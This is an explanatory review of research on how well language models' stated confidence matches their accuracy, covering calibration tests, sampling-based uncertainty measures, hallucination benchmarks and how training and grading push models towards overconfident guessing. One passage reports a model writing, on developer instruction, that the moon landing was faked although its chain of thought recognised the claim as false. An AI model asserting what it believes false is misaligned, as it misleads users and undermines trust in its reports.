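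All six models were more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own. The average increase was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for a stated percentage and 26.8 for a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The 26.8-point average is the basis of the paper's headline figure of up to 26%. The effect varied greatly between models. On stated percentages, Llama 3.1 70B gained 1.5 points and Qwen3 30B gained 35.4. Confidence also increased in school mathematics and in questions without listed options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 7.6 to 22.2 points on MMLU.

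Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was 198 to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the model's turn, and 135 to 243% when they were in the user's message. Many chatbots tend to agree with their users, which would produce higher totals for answers in the user's message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that an answer's presence in the model's own turn serves as evidence that the answer is right, since the model would otherwise have given a different one.

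One recommended remedy, which needs no retraining, is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. On MMLU this reduced average ECE by 0.098 to 0.261. But three quarters of the answers in this test were wrong and the models were overconfident, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The researchers measured ECE, the Brier score and average confidence, but not AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The remedy therefore brings confidence closer to the right level, but it may not help a tester pick out the wrong answers.

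### Letting the model answer or pass

A tester can also try to infer confidence from a choice. In RiskEval, a test by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, a right answer earns 1 point, a pass earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. If the model's confidence is c, its expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) × λ

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses λ points and passing scores 0, a model with confidence c has an expected score of c − λ(1 − c) when it answers. This is at least 0 when c is at least λ/(1 + λ). To get the highest expected score, the model should therefore answer only above 50% confidence if the penalty is 1, and only above 90% if it is 9. If a model following this rule answers at a penalty of 3 but passes at 4, its confidence is between 75% and 80%.

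The ten models tested, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, almost never passed on a question, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference. Their choices therefore gave no useful estimate of confidence.

Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide which answers to keep. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved, but none reached 0, the score for declining every question, because they gave too many wrong answers with high stated confidence.

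The models in Kumaran's study withdrew answers more often. Those that didn't write out their reasoning withdrew their answer on 6 to 83% of questions, depending on the model and the test, and more often when it was wrong. They chose whether to withdraw in a separate prompt, after answering, and weren't told of any penalty. The two studies used different models, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

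### Comparing repeated answers by meaning

Sampling agreement uses the randomness in a model's output. If the model gives different answers to the same question on different runs, at least one must be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues call such arbitrary errors confabulations. In their example, a model sometimes says correctly that the cancer drug sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, and sometimes says that it targets KRAS G12D.

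Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. The tester samples about ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model can make these comparisons. Suppose ten answers about Australia's capital fall into three groups:

| Meaning | Number of answers | Share, p | −p × ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
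| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p = 0.90

The entropy of the answers' meanings would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same, and 2.30 if they all meant different things. An entropy calculated from exact wordings could reach 2.30 even if every answer meant "Canberra". The share of the largest group, here 0.6, is a simpler measure that already lies between 0 and 1. Entropy also reflects how the other answers are spread. If the remaining four had all said "Sydney", the largest share would still be 0.6 but the entropy would fall to 0.67.

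Counting the answers in each group requires only the model's text. If output probabilities are available, the tester can add up the probabilities of the answers in each group instead, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. The grouping can go wrong, as in one case where it separated answers that gave a full date from one that gave only the year, which made the model look uncertain about a fact it had right.

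Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Checking whether sampled answers agree can't expose an error the model makes every time. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and always answers "Sydney", the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not cover consistent errors, such as those a model learns from false statements in its training data.

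Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this blind spot. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. On a set of science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. They then used four models and two sets of questions to test how well several methods separated each kind of error from right answers.

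| Method | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Answer probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition. Self-consistent errors have little or no entropy, while some right answers vary across samples, so the errors often look more certain than the right answers. The other two results are more informative because neither method compares samples. Self-consistent errors also tend to have high token probabilities, and the model tends to accept them when asked to judge its own answers.

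Rewording the question may not reveal an error either. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes a medical question that two versions of Llama 3 8B got wrong. The version with post-training gave the same wrong answer however the question was worded, which looks to a user like reliable knowledge.

A different model may not make the same error. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error in Tan and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. This is compatible with the 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found, because the 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which Qwen made such errors, including those that Llama answered correctly.

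Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this into a measure of confidence. The team, led from MIT, converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates how similar the lists are. It then combines two quantities:

self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

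cross-model disagreement = average similarity among its own answers − average similarity to other models' answers

The sum, which the researchers call total uncertainty, is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers and the other models' answers. Suppose the model and one of four comparison models always answer "Sydney", while the other three always answer "Canberra". If similarity is 1 for the same city and 0 for different ones, the model's self-disagreement is 0 but its total uncertainty is 0.75.

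To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used ten answers for each method, either ten from one model or two from each of five models. The five were open-weight, similar in size and from different companies. Over ten sets of questions and tasks combined, AUROC rose from 0.707 with self-disagreement alone to 0.746 with total uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, wrong answers had clearly higher cross-model disagreement than right ones, so the method catches some of the errors that sampling one model misses.

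Hamidieh and colleagues also compared total uncertainty with older methods on one of the five models, Mistral 7B. The average AUROC over eight sets of questions was 0.72 for total uncertainty, 0.58 for semantic entropy, 0.57 for the probability of the whole answer and 0.49 for P(True). Semantic entropy's lead over simple token probabilities was about 0.01, compared with about 0.10 in the study by Farquhar and colleagues. Each set had only 100 prompts, so small differences are weak evidence, but a method's advantage in one study may not carry over to another.

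Comparing models' answers works best when a question has one right answer that the models phrase in similar ways. Gains were small on questions with many acceptable answers, where models can disagree without any of them being wrong. Weaker comparison models can also make a stronger model's right answers look doubtful. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models on a set of school mathematics problems, but its AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.63 when the other models' answers were included.

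The method fails if all the models share the same false belief. Since more accurate models agree more in their errors, comparing today's strongest models may expose fewer errors than these results suggest.

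## How confident are language models when they are wrong?

Language models tend to state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, and they give many of their wrong answers with high confidence. How overconfident they are varies with the model, the difficulty of the questions and how the testers chose them. In the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 11 models from 2024 and 2025 stated an average confidence of 88% and got 79% of their answers right. Averages calculated from the study's figures for each model and question set are lower, about 81% and 72%, but the gap is still nine points.

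### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

That nine-point gap combines question sets where the models were overconfident with others where they were too cautious. The figures below are averages over the 11 models.

| Question set | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading passages from the SAT, a US college entrance test | 82% | 94% | −12 points |
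| Science trivia | 91% | 96% | −5 points |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 points |
| Supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% | +17 points |
| Logic puzzles from the LSAT, a US law school entrance test | 84% | 59% | +25 points |

People become more overconfident as questions get harder, and they are underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known about this pattern since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

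Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. On the logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each got at least 95% right. The other seven models got 29 to 45% right, yet their stated confidence was 64 to 90%. Llama 3.1 70B had higher stated confidence than o3 (90% compared with 82%), but it got 38% of the puzzles right while o3 got 97%.

In the set with supplied answers, each model judged answers that the prompt described as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this framing alone raises confidence. Of the supplied answers, 52% were right. Average confidence again differed widely between models, at 54% for o3 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.

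### A test with known probabilities

Question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which they could change difficulty and keep the task the same. The prompt gives a person's sex and the age they have already reached, such as an American man who has lived to 25. The model guesses how old the person will be at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables then give the true probability:

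true probability = Σᵢ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for ages i from g − r to g + r

Here g is the guess, r is the allowed distance in years, Sᵢ is the chance of living to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Suppose a model guesses that someone who has reached 80 will die at 88, with an allowed distance of one year. If the chances of living to 87, 88 and 89 are 50%, 44% and 38%, and the chances of dying at those ages are 12%, 14% and 16%, the true probability that the guess is within a year is 0.060 + 0.062 + 0.061, or about 18%. The tester can compare this with the model's stated confidence, without the luck involved in marking a single answer right or wrong.

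When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average stated confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

The researchers also calculated how fast overconfidence grew as the best achievable probability fell. Roughly, a slope of 1 means that a model's confidence did not change with difficulty, and a slope of 0 means that it fell in step with the best achievable probability. The slope averaged 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of almost exactly 1, and its confidence averaged 80% against a true probability of 53%.

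Some models may have learned the life tables in training. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to check answers for signs of specific table values. It flagged strong signs in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of those from o3, and almost none of those from Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model whose slope was only 0.18. Memorised tables therefore don't explain the reasoning models' whole advantage.

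### How noise alone can produce the pattern

A model can show a hard-easy effect even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy for a model, which gets 90% of them right, and half are hard, with 50% right. The model can tell which kind a question is only three times in four. Among the questions that look easy to it, three quarters really are easy, so its accuracy on them is

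0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80

Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a model answers 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. If it misjudges the difficulty of a quarter of each group, its accuracy is 80% on the questions that look easy to it and 60% on those that look hard. It is perfectly calibrated if it states those percentages as its confidence. But its average confidence is 75% on the questions that are actually easy (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60%) and 65% on those that are actually hard. A tester who used only the hard questions would therefore report 15 points of overconfidence.

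LifeEval describes noise of this kind as the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect and attributes part of the nine-point gap to the difficulty of its questions. Noise explains LifeEval's own results less well, because the prompt states the age and the allowed distance. That is enough information for a model to tell that a guess will probably miss when it must be within one year. The chat models' confidence responded too little to this information, and post-training may have raised it further.

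### Questions chosen because models failed them

Models have much larger calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 experts in dozens of subjects. When the test appeared in early 2025, models got less than 10% right and had calibration errors of more than 80 points. On the Scale Labs leaderboard in autumn 2026, the errors ranged from 20 to 89 points. The top model got 54.8% right with an error of 39 points, the second 46.5% with 20, and the third 46.4% with 51. These are RMS calibration errors, which can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the second model's average confidence was at most about 67%.

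The way the organisers chose the questions makes models look overconfident. They sent a question with an exact answer to human review only if several leading models of the time failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if those models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this screening.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. If a tester keeps only those 200, the model's accuracy on them is 0 and its calibration error is 80 points. When a model fails nearly every question on a test, its calibration error is a poor measure of its general calibration, but it is close to the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. That confidence was very high for the models of early 2025.

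Newer models weren't used to screen the questions, so the effect of selection on them should be weaker. It probably hasn't disappeared, because Kim and colleagues found that different models tend to make similar errors. But selection can't easily explain why the second and third models on the leaderboard had calibration errors of 20 and 51 points when their accuracy was almost the same. Both answered the same questions, so the difference must come from the models or their settings.

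Wrong answer keys also inflate the figures. If a tenth of the keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly with full confidence would score 90% and appear overconfident by ten points. Scale Labs removed errors that the public reported by March 2025. Its partner, the Center for AI Safety, has kept correcting a separate version, most recently in September 2026. Scale Labs expects leading models to reach a "noise ceiling" on the original questions, where faults in the test hide further progress. Faulty keys cause a larger share of the apparent errors in better models. Still, errors in a tenth of the keys would account for only about a quarter of the first model's 39 points.

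Results look better on *ConfidenceBench*, whose lead author wrote all 200 multiple-choice questions by hand. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

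Other models did much worse. Five of the 15 had a worse Brier score than the 0.1875 (0.25 × 0.75) expected from someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was newer than several of the models that scored better. Its stated confidence was nearly always either around 25% or above 80%.

### How many wrong answers come with high confidence

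Users can't tell from a model's average overconfidence how confident it will be when it gives a wrong answer. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five mostly older models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and counted each model's wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 80%. The last column below shows that count as a share of all the model's wrong answers.

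| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Share of wrong answers with at least 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 90% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 99% |

GPT-4o was only five percentage points less accurate than GPT-5, but its wrong answers were four times as likely to have high confidence. A doctor who checked only answers with confidence below 80% would catch most of GPT-5's errors but only about one in six of GPT-4o's.

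The researchers then added warnings to the prompts, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Confidence and accuracy hardly changed. They interpret the stable confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty, but since the clinical facts were the same and accuracy was also stable, a well-calibrated model had no reason to lower its confidence.

Their second experiment is stronger evidence. They replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 still chose one of the wrong options 81% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 62% of the time. GPT-5's average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, which was far too little, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 91% to 97%.

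The wording of the new option may have contributed to these results. The questions still contained all their clinical details, so a model that knew the missing answer could reasonably consider "insufficient information" false as well. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) instead used the option "None of the other answers is correct," which fits this situation better. In a separate condition, it removed clinical details and offered an option saying there was not enough information. It also told models they could pick such an option. Claude Opus 4.8 did so on 80 to 82 of 100 questions in each condition and chose a wrong answer on the rest. Because the model, the questions and the instructions all differed, it is unclear from the two studies how much of the improvement came from the wording.

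Newer models don't reliably lower their confidence when they are wrong either. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, about a folder of invented financial documents. Adding irrelevant documents to the folder lowered the accuracy of all six, with Gemini 3.1 Pro falling from 85% to 68%. According to Sánchez, the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. But an audit of the automatic grader found that several of the study's conclusions depended on the marking. If a grader wrongly rejects a confident answer, that answer counts as a confident error. The test also had only 41 questions, which each model answered three times with and without the irrelevant documents.

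### When confidence carries no signal

If a model is overconfident by a similar amount on every answer, its confidence can still help users find the errors. Most models' confidence didn't help with this in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026). The study showed six models three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, with a confidence for each match. The table shows accuracy and confidence when the prompt gave no background. The correlation between confidence and correctness covers four versions of the prompt and can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

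| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

In this test, the confidence stated for an answer was a better guide to which model had given it than to whether it was right. Only Claude Fable 5 gave higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, and the relation was weak. GPT-5.6 Sol resembles the imaginary model A, which gave every answer the same confidence. Its average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly but was useless for telling right matches from wrong ones. DeepSeek V4 stated a confidence close to 88% almost every time.

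Lee makes clear that the study is very narrow. It used only three texts, and they reverse the usual link between style and age, since the 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer and the 45-year-old the most casual one. A model that treats formal writing as a sign of age will be wrong on such texts, and it will be more confident the more it relies on that sign. On ordinary texts, the same habit could make the model more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The three matches in a session also depend on one another, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 2,019 independent matches.

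Results were more encouraging on a harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry. On the 87 conjectures it attempted, its estimates ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.714.

### Answering or abstaining on factual questions

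Benchmarks of factual knowledge often measure confident errors without asking models how confident they are. They let the model decline to answer, and treat a wrong answer as a sign that it should have declined. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed such a test, *AA-Omniscience*, for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The first version had 6,000 questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis used a language model to generate the questions from academic and industry sources. Models answer from memory, without searching the web.

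Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which followed in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. It reports two measures alongside accuracy:

net score = % right − % wrong

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) of 46, so it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 32% it did not answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

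Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and declined or only partly answered the other 37% (shares are rounded). It gave fewer right answers than Fable 5.1, but when it answered, it was wrong about 7% of the time, compared with roughly 24% for Fable 5.1. The earlier Claude Fable 5 had a similar profile to Fable 5.1. It ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucinations, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI report on its release.

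The hallucination rate measures how willing a model is to abstain, not how well calibrated it is. A model that answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 95 right has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it answered the other five wrongly instead of declining. The rate would be the same even if the model's confidence in each answer were perfectly calibrated. A model that gets 10 right and declines the other 90 has a rate of 0%.

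The net score works like RiskEval with a penalty of 1, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a wrong answer does a user three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the user would want the model to answer only when that chance is above 75%. With a penalty of 3, the figures above would give Fable 5.1 a score of 68 − 3 × 22 = 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. The ranking of models on such a test therefore depends partly on how harmful its designers consider an error.

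Developers have started to publish similar results for their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a net score of 57 for Mythos 5.1 on the public questions of AA-Omniscience. This score isn't comparable with Fable 5.1's 46 because Anthropic published it in September 2026, before version 1.1 of the benchmark removed the easier questions.

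Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was about the same or slightly lower, so the added right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out. This suggests that the model was right on only about half of the extra questions it answered. Answering at that accuracy neither raises nor lowers the net score, but it gives users many more errors along with the extra facts.

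Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently even when they have the knowledge to avoid them. On MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest than other recent Claude models. When the developer's instructions called for it, the model would write that the moon landing was faked, even though it had recognised in its chain of thought that the claim was false. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5 describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

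Some judgements that language models make, such as how novel an idea is, have no answer key. Anthropic had teams of experts use Claude Mythos 5.2 in a biology exercise, and described the model in its system card as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The model tended to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work, an error that a test of factual recall would miss.

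## Why are language models overconfident?

Some of the overconfidence that testers measure comes from the tests themselves. Models rate an answer more highly when it is presented as their own, and questions chosen because earlier models failed them make later models look overconfident. Researchers trace much of the rest to how developers train and grade models. Training that rewards right answers can raise the probabilities models give their answers, and benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing. Some researchers argue that long reasoning makes a model more certain of its mistakes, but others have found the opposite.

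### Training to predict and training for reward

During pre-training, a model incurs a penalty of −log p for each token, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 60% of the texts that begin in a certain way continue with one word and 40% with another. If the model gives the first word probability p and the second 1 − p, its average penalty is

−0.6 × log p − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

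The expected penalty is smallest when p is 0.6. The penalty is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, and it moves the model's probabilities towards the real frequencies.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training, works differently. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Suppose a model can't tell certain questions apart, and one answer is right for 60% of them and another for 40%. If a right answer earns 1 point and the model gives the first answer with probability p, its expected reward is

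0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

This is largest when p is 1. With enough training, the model always gives the first answer, so that answer's token probability is 100% even though it is right only 60% of the time.

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) link overconfidence to PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. It applies the same adjustment to every token in an answer, including words that had nothing to do with its success. According to *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026), this helps to push token probabilities towards certainty, even in reasoning that stays wrong. Xie and colleagues extend their argument to DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO rewards a model for widening the gap between the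 two answers' probabilities, without tying either probability to how often that answer is right.

The best-known early evidence is a pair of charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. The charts cover only one model and one question format, and they don't show how much each step in post-training contributed to the change.

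These arguments concern token probabilities rather than the confidence a model states in its answer. Pre-training teaches a model to state the number a person would probably have written, such as "90%", regardless of how likely the model itself is to be right. Human feedback may also raise stated confidence. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) suggests that this happens because raters prefer confident, coherent answers.

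### One model, three kinds of further training

Xie and colleagues tested their explanation on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They trained three copies on the same data, one with GRPO, one with DPO and one with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning has the same objective as pre-training, but uses selected examples. For tasks with fixed options, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option divided by the total probability of all the options. For the other tasks, they used a version of P(True) that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The figures are averages over seven tasks.

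| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning cut ECE by almost four fifths and also improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. GRPO and DPO lowered ECE too, and the only figure that got worse compared with the starting model was DPO's AUROC, although Xie and colleagues write that both methods made confidence less reliable. Higher accuracy explains much of the drop in ECE, because an overconfident model that gets more answers right with the same confidence has a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. With GRPO, accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8 points. With DPO, accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6 points.

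The experiment can't show how much reinforcement learning originally damaged calibration, because Qwen3-4B had already gone through GRPO before the experiment began. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) has a similar limit, because most confidences were already near 1 before GRPO and stayed there afterward. GRPO did produce models about 3% more accurate than supervised fine-tuning did. Both studies show that supervised fine-tuning can reduce overconfidence and that further reward training does little to correct it.

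Post-training doesn't always leave token probabilities poorly calibrated. Xie and colleagues tested GLM-4 9B, a post-trained assistant, without training it further. Its expected calibration error was between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four tasks with fixed answer options, but between 0.137 and 0.315 on the three where it judged its own answers.

Extreme confidences are a practical problem for a system that searches for information only when the model is unsure. When Xie and colleagues raised the confidence threshold for searching from 0.1 to 0.9 in such a system for trivia questions, the share of questions on which the original model searched rose only from 25% to 31%, because few of its confidences lay in between. With supervised fine-tuning, the same change in threshold raised the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model searched on 58% of questions and achieved 95%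 of the accuracy gain it would have had from always searching.

### Why a model that predicts text well makes errors

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offer a broader explanation that begins with pre-training. They ask why a model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none, and answer by comparing the task of writing valid text with the task of recognising it.

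Imagine a test made up half of valid texts from the training distribution and half of false but plausible ones drawn at random. Any language model can take this test. If E is the number of possible false texts, the rule is to call a text valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here the error rate is how often the model generates a false text, and V is the number of possible valid texts. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of real text above it. Pre-training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its penalty just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

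The proof counts two kinds of misclassification:

- Some false texts lie above the threshold. Each has a probability of more than 1/E, so if they make up a share s of all false texts, the model generates one of them with a probability of at least s.
- Some valid texts lie below the threshold. If they make up a share m of real text, the model must put at least m − δ of its probability below the threshold. At most V/E of this can go to valid texts, since each gets no more than 1/E, and the rest goes to false ones.

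Adding the two gives an error rate of at least s + m − V/E − δ. The misclassification rate is (s + m)/2 because the two halves of the test have equal weight, and substituting it gives the formula.

Good language models rarely make spelling errors because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if someone's birthday isn't in the training text, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that occur only once in a sample estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is lower because it subtracts correction terms, including one for the model's miscalibration, δ. Even if δ were zero, the bound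 would be about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion.

This part of the argument explains errors better than it explains overconfidence. A base model with no information about a birthday might give each date a probability of about 0.3%, which is perfectly calibrated. But a reader who sees only the text gets a single date stated as fact.

### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Some also use a language model as the grader, and it may mark a plausible wrong answer as right.

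*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher.

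Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the same scoring as in RiskEval, with the penalty set so that answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 version misprints it as 2). A model that answers at 60% confidence loses 0.6 points on average, and one that answers at 90% gains 0.6. Benchmarks could instead give 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer, and the best choice between answering and abstaining would be the same.

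The 2026 version tested how this scoring would affect a simple way to reduce errors. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered SimpleQA questions twice, and abstained if they judged their two answers inconsistent. This check reduced both errors and accuracy, so the models scored better without it under ordinary scoring. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, all four models scored better with the check at penalties of 1, 3 and 9. They also scored better with it at no penalty, but in that case the check meant choosing the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

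Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, unlike the models in RiskEval, which almost never abstained, but they still didn't abstain enough.

### Objections to the grading explanation

Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search will not eliminate the problem, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find, and right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess whenever a search fails. They also argue that falsehoods are inevitable only in base models, which are trained just to predict text. A program that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would predict text poorly.

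Choosing the penalty for a wrong answer is hard because the harm from an error depends on who uses the answer and for what. Kalai and colleagues accept this and argue that even an arbitrary confidence threshold is useful if the prompt states it, since a good model can then adapt to any threshold. They also acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" doesn't account for how serious an error is. A biography with one wrong date would count the same as one that is false throughout.

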